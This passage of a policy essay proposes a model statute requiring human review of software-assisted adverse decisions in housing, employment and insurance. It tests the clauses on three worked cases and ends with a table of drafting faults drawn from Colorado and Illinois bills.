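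Colorado's retention period has some gaps that a drafter can easily close. The three years run from the decision, not the review, so if a review finishes 135 days after the decision, the deployer may delete the record of that review a little over two and a half years later. The examples in the Colorado General Assembly's text all concern software, such as version identifiers and changelogs, and do not mention reviewers. Developers have to keep their records for only three years after creating them. If a developer wrote its instructions in January 2027 and a lender relied on them in December 2029, the developer could delete them a month later, while the lender would have to keep its own records until December 2032.

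The state's consumer protection law also lets an action begin up to three years after someone discovered, or should have discovered, a deceptive practice. By the time a tenant finds out that software helped to reject her, the landlord may have lawfully deleted the only proof of what the reviewer read. A better rule would start the retention period at the end of the review, continue it for as long as anyone can still bring a claim, and stop all deletion once a person objects. If nobody has challenged the decision, deployers could delete the minute-by-minute access data much sooner and keep the list of documents opened, the total time and the written reasons. That would remove most of what makes the logs intrusive for reviewers.

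## A model statute tested on three cases

The ten clauses below are illustrative and not specific to any jurisdiction. They ban unreviewed decisions where the resulting loss is hardest to undo and provide review on request for the rest. A legislature would need to add definitions and adapt the verbs, sums and enforcement provisions to its own law.

### The clauses

> **1. Covered decisions.** This Act applies to an adverse outcome in housing, employment, education, credit, insurance, healthcare or public benefits if an output about the person (a) produced the outcome without a human decision, (b) reached anyone who took part in the decision, or (c) determined which people or information they considered. Closing an application or leaving it unread is an adverse outcome. This Act binds public bodies. It covers software that a contractor or employee uses for the deployer's decisions, even without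 the deployer's approval.

These routes resemble the three that Barnes & Thornburg list for Colorado's presumption, but here they are the test itself, so nobody has to work out how much weight a manager gave a score. The last sentence covers recruiters who use public tools such as ChatGPT that their employer never bought. The main alternative is much narrower:

> This Act applies to an adverse outcome that software alone has decided.

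This version suits a law that prohibits such decisions outright, because a ban with the broad trigger would stop anyone from looking at a score. It should also specify that approving an output without reading the file does not count as a human decision.

> **2. Ban.** A deployer must not issue an adverse outcome that ends or reduces something the person already has, or that refuses or delays medical care, until a natural person has reviewed it.

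A stricter ban would cover every refusal:

> A deployer must not issue any adverse outcome until a natural person has reviewed it.

A legislature should choose this option if few of the people affected are likely to object, or if nobody knows how often the software is wrong. It needs far more reviewers, so it is easier to apply to one benefits agency than to every lender and landlord in a state.

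> **3. Duty to review.** (1) When a deployer issues any other adverse outcome, it must tell the person that it used software and how to object. If the person objects within 60 days, the deployer must have a natural person review the outcome. It must not treat anyone worse for objecting. (2) In every review under this Act, the reviewer must open the primary evidence, including at least one source other than the software's data; consider whatever the person has sent; and write down which facts justify the outcome. If the facts do not justify the outcome, the reviewer must change it.

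Subsection (2) has the reviewer start with the evidence, because any landlord can read a rent record but few could audit software. An example in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft reverses this order. A company declines to renew the lease of a tenant who has always paid on time and broken no rules. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and must audit the software, and examines the tenant's evidence afresh only if the company cannot repair the software.

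The alternative is general oversight:

> Trained staff who can alter or stop the software's decisions must oversee it continuously.

This is close to the Illinois General Assembly's *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act* (HB 3567, 2025). The bill defines review as "review, oversight, and control" of the decision-making process and does not mention a case file. Such oversight makes sense for decisions made too fast for anyone to read a file, such as ranking emergency calls. When people have filled in applications, it would let a supervisor watch a dashboard instead of reading them.

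> **4. Reviewer's powers.** The reviewer must be able to obtain more evidence and to change the outcome without anyone's approval. The reviewer must not be the person who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate. The deployer must not penalise a reviewer for changing an outcome, or set a target for how many outcomes reviewers confirm or change.

A drafter could replace the second sentence with a rule about the order of work:

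> The reviewer must record a provisional decision before seeing the output.

This is worth the effort for decisions that deserve an hour of someone's time, such as dismissals and findings of fraud. It also helps a small deployer with only one person who understands the subject.

> **5. Information.** The deployer must give the reviewer the case file, the output, any cut-off, the personal data that the software used, and the factors that most affected the output. A reviewer who has the case file but lacks any of the rest must decide without relying on the output.

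A stricter version makes the explanation a condition of every review:

> A review does not count unless the reviewer knew the principal factors behind the output.

Colorado's definition comes close to this. A legislature should prefer the strict version when the output includes information that cannot be found in the case file, such as a billing pattern across thousands of claims.

> **6. Records.** The deployer must record who carried out the review, when it began and ended, which documents the reviewer opened, and what the reviewer decided and why. The deployer's system must log the times and documents automatically. The deployer must keep the record for as long as anyone can bring a claim about the outcome.

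Colorado's act takes a more general approach, roughly as follows:

> The deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied with this Act.

That is enough where a regulator already specifies what the files must contain, as in much of banking. It may also be the only practical rule for very small deployers that work on paper.

> **7. Burden of proof.** If a person shows that a deployer uses software in decisions of the kind in dispute, the deployer must prove that this Act did not apply or that the deployer complied with it. If the deployer cannot produce the record of a review, the court or regulator must presume that no review took place.

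The milder alternative requires the deployer only to produce its record:

> The person affected must give reasons for believing that the review was missing or inadequate. The deployer must then produce its record.

A legislature should prefer this version if a breach carries criminal or punitive penalties, because the accuser normally has to prove those cases. Either version could borrow a rule from Colorado's August draft. Under that rule, if the deployer got a piece of personal data from someone else and has no document to support it, the person's word that it is wrong is enough to get it corrected.

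> **8. Exceptions.** Clause 3 does not apply to a refusal of credit of $1,000 or less if the deployer tells the person the reason. A deployer may withhold its fraud-detection methods from the person affected, but not from the reviewer. If the law forbids the deployer to tell the person about a flag, the deployer must review the outcome without waiting for an objection.

Instead of fixed exceptions, a drafter could qualify the whole duty:

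> The deployer must provide review on request to the extent commercially reasonable.

This may be necessary in a law that covers businesses too different for a single sum to suit them all. It also requires a regulator with enough staff to check the deployers' cost figures.

> **9. Deadlines.** The deployer must complete a review and send the reasons to the person within three working days if someone else may obtain what the person applied for, or if delay could harm the person's health. In any other case it has 30 days.

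A drafter could add a duty to wait:

> The deployer must not give what the person applied for to anyone else until it has replied.

This works well for public housing and school places, but a private landlord loses about $55 each day a $1,650-a-month flat stands empty, and could face one objection after another.

> **10. Remedy.** (1) A review counts only if it complies with clauses 3(2), 4 and 5. (2) If a deployer breaches clause 2, the outcome has no effect unless the person accepts it. (3) If a person objects under clause 3 and the deployer does not complete a review in time, the deployer must decide the case again without the output and pay the person $1,000 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. (4) The person affected and the regulator may each enforce this Act.

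The alternative leaves enforcement to the regulator and gives deployers time to put things right:

> Only the regulator may enforce this Act. It must first give the deployer 60 days to correct the breach.

This is reasonable for the first year or two, while deployers hire and train reviewers, if the clause has an end date. Legislators could also stagger the starting dates. Crenshaw asked Colorado for a delay of at least a year or, failing that, a phase-in with human review among the first duties. Such support from a business lobby is useful to a legislature that cannot introduce every duty at once.

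### The landlord's clerk

A letting company advertises a flat for $1,650 a month. Its screening tool scores one applicant 48 out of 100, and the company's cut-off is 60. A clerk opens the score and approves the refusal nine seconds later. He never opens the application, which includes a good reference from her landlord of six years. Her score is low because a database matched her to the eviction record of someone with the same name.

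She objects that afternoon and attaches the court record, which shows a different date of birth. On Tuesday the company replies that a member of staff has already reviewed her application. On Wednesday it lets the flat to someone else.

She was applying for something new, so the ban in clause 2 does not apply and the company could send its first refusal without a review. But it broke clause 3 by not reviewing the refusal after she objected. The clerk's approval does not count as that review because he opened none of the primary evidence and could not have considered a court record she had not yet sent.

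The access log settles the question because it shows a nine-second review with only the score open. If the company has no log, clause 7 leads to the same result. If she pays $120 a month more for a similar flat on a one-year lease, her loss is $1,440, and the company owes her that instead of the $1,000 minimum.

Under the narrow version of clause 1, the company would argue that the Act does not apply because the clerk made the decision. A court might reject that argument, but the applicant would have to litigate it first. CCIA asked Colorado to go further and presume that its act does not apply to general-purpose AI tools if a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output. Under that presumption, if the company had asked a general chatbot to score its applicants, the clerk's authority could have been enough to end her case, even though the clerk never used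 it.

The Illinois-style version of clause 3 would also favour the company if the clerk had training and could have stopped the refusal. The 60-day correction period in clause 10 would let the company read her application in the seventh week and owe her nothing. The duty to wait in clause 9 would have helped her most, because the flat would still have been empty when a reviewer opened the court record. Three days' delay would have cost the company about $165.

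### The upheld dismissal

Software at a warehouse counts 11 late arrivals by one worker in 90 days and proposes dismissing him. The company's policy allows dismissal for more than eight. A personnel manager from another site spends 35 minutes on the worker's file. Leave records show that two of the late arrivals followed approved medical appointments, and shift sheets signed by a supervisor confirm the other nine. The manager records these findings, cites the documents and upholds the dismissal. The worker challenges the dismissal because the same manager has upheld 19 of the 20 that the software proposed that year.

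Nobody disputes that the manager read the file, so the remaining question is whether he could have changed the result, as clause 4 requires. The best evidence that he could is the twentieth dismissal, which he reversed on his own signature without being overruled or penalised. In his reasons, he also corrected the software's count from 11 to nine, which he could not have done by copying the proposal. The 95 percent confirmation rate proves little by itself. The company complied with the Act, although the worker may still have a claim under ordinary employment law.

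The result would be different if a regional director had e-mailed reviewers asking them to "keep reversals under 5 percent." That request sets a target, so the review would not count, and the dismissal would have no effect even though the facts supported it.

The dismissal would also fail under the alternative wording of clause 4, because the log shows that the manager saw the software's proposal before he opened the file. The company would need a new reviewer to start from the file. If that took two weeks and the worker earned $900 a week, the company would pay $1,800 in wages and probably reach the same decision. It could avoid this in future by having its system hide the proposal until the reviewer has recorded a view.

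### The insurer's doctor

A 74-year-old woman is in a rehabilitation centre after breaking her hip. On day 15 her insurer's software flags her claim as one where cover might end. The insurer's doctor has her full medical record and reads it for 22 minutes. The flag comes without a reason, and the software's developer treats the factors behind it as a trade secret. A therapist noted the day before that the patient could not yet stand without help. The doctor ends cover because the stay "exceeds the expected recovery period".

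The insurer had to have the case reviewed before it ended cover. Under clause 5, the doctor had to decide without relying on the flag, because she did not know the factors behind it. Her written reasons cite an expected recovery period that is not in the medical record or in any clinical guideline the insurer can point to, so it can only have come from the software. The time log shows that she read the record, but not that she based her decision on it. The review therefore does not count, and the insurer must keep paying until a proper review supports ending cover. At $600 a day, a new review that takes five days costs it $3,000.

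The decision could have stood if the therapist's notes had said that the patient had climbed a flight of stairs unaided, and the doctor had cited this as the reason she could continue treatment at home. The insurer would then have complied with clause 5, even though nobody explained the flag.

Under the strict alternative, the insurer would lose on either set of notes, because the doctor did not know the principal factors. That would pressure the developer to disclose them, but it would also make the insurer repeat medically sound reviews. Colorado's act would probably not apply to the case, since it exempts most health plans.

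### A checklist of drafting faults

HB 3567 has several faults in one short bill. The Illinois General Assembly text requires agencies to test a system before they use it, every two years after that, and before any material change, and to publish the results. But it does not require a record of any individual review, assign the burden of proving that one took place, set a deadline, or give the claimant a remedy. The published assessment must describe how people learn about the system, but only if a procedure for this exists ("if any").

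The bill's definition of public benefits leaves out "any federal program that is administered by the federal government or the State". Read literally, that excludes food assistance, a federal programme run by the state. Another paragraph covers anything with a material impact on a person's welfare, which probably brings food assistance back in, but an agency could dispute that. A third paragraph protects the rights of "an individual who shall use the automated decision-making system", which describes the caseworker better than the claimant. The matching paragraph on procurement lacks those words, so they are probably an editing mistake. An agency must also stop using a system if it finds biased outcomes in its own assessment, which gives it a reason to assess the system less thoroughly.

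A single letter can also change what a law covers. The Colorado General Assembly's 6 May 2026 text of SB 26-189 excluded tools that present information "for human review of administrative processing". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describes the enacted law's exclusion as covering "human review or administrative processing". With "or", a deployer could argue that a file-routing tool is exempt even if nobody reads the files.

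| Fault in the text | How it shows itself in practice |
|---|---|
| An undefined adjective, such as "meaningful" or "egregious" | The parties argue about the word instead of the file. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's enforcement policy gave no examples of "egregious" violations and would not bind later decisions. |
| A duty without records | The deployer says that its reviewers always read the file, and nobody can check. |
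| An exception larger than the rule | The law lists a field but exempts most of the organisations in it. The Colorado General Assembly text of 6 May excludes "databases" and "calculators" without saying what they may be used for, so a landlord might call a scoring formula either one. |
| A trigger that one click can defeat | Deployers add an "approve" button, and complaints fail before anyone looks at the evidence. |
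| A right to review without notice | Very few people ask, and the deployer cites the low number as proof that its decisions are sound. |
| Oversight of the system instead of the case | Staff watch error rates on a dashboard while wrong refusals go out. |
| A power that costs the reviewer something to use | Confirming takes one click, but reversing needs a form and a manager's signature, so reversals almost stop. |
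| A target for reversals or confirmations | The monthly figures settle just inside the target, whatever the cases were like. |
| A burden of proof on the person without the evidence | Claimants lose because they cannot show what the reviewer opened. |
| A deadline without a consequence | The reply arrives after someone else has the flat or the job. |
| A correction period with no end date | Deployers review only the cases that the regulator asks about. |
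| A penalty for finding a problem | Deployers test rarely, and the tests find nothing. |
| A term left over from an earlier draft | The parties litigate whether one clause covers the same decisions as the rest, as they could over "deactivation" in California's SB 947. |
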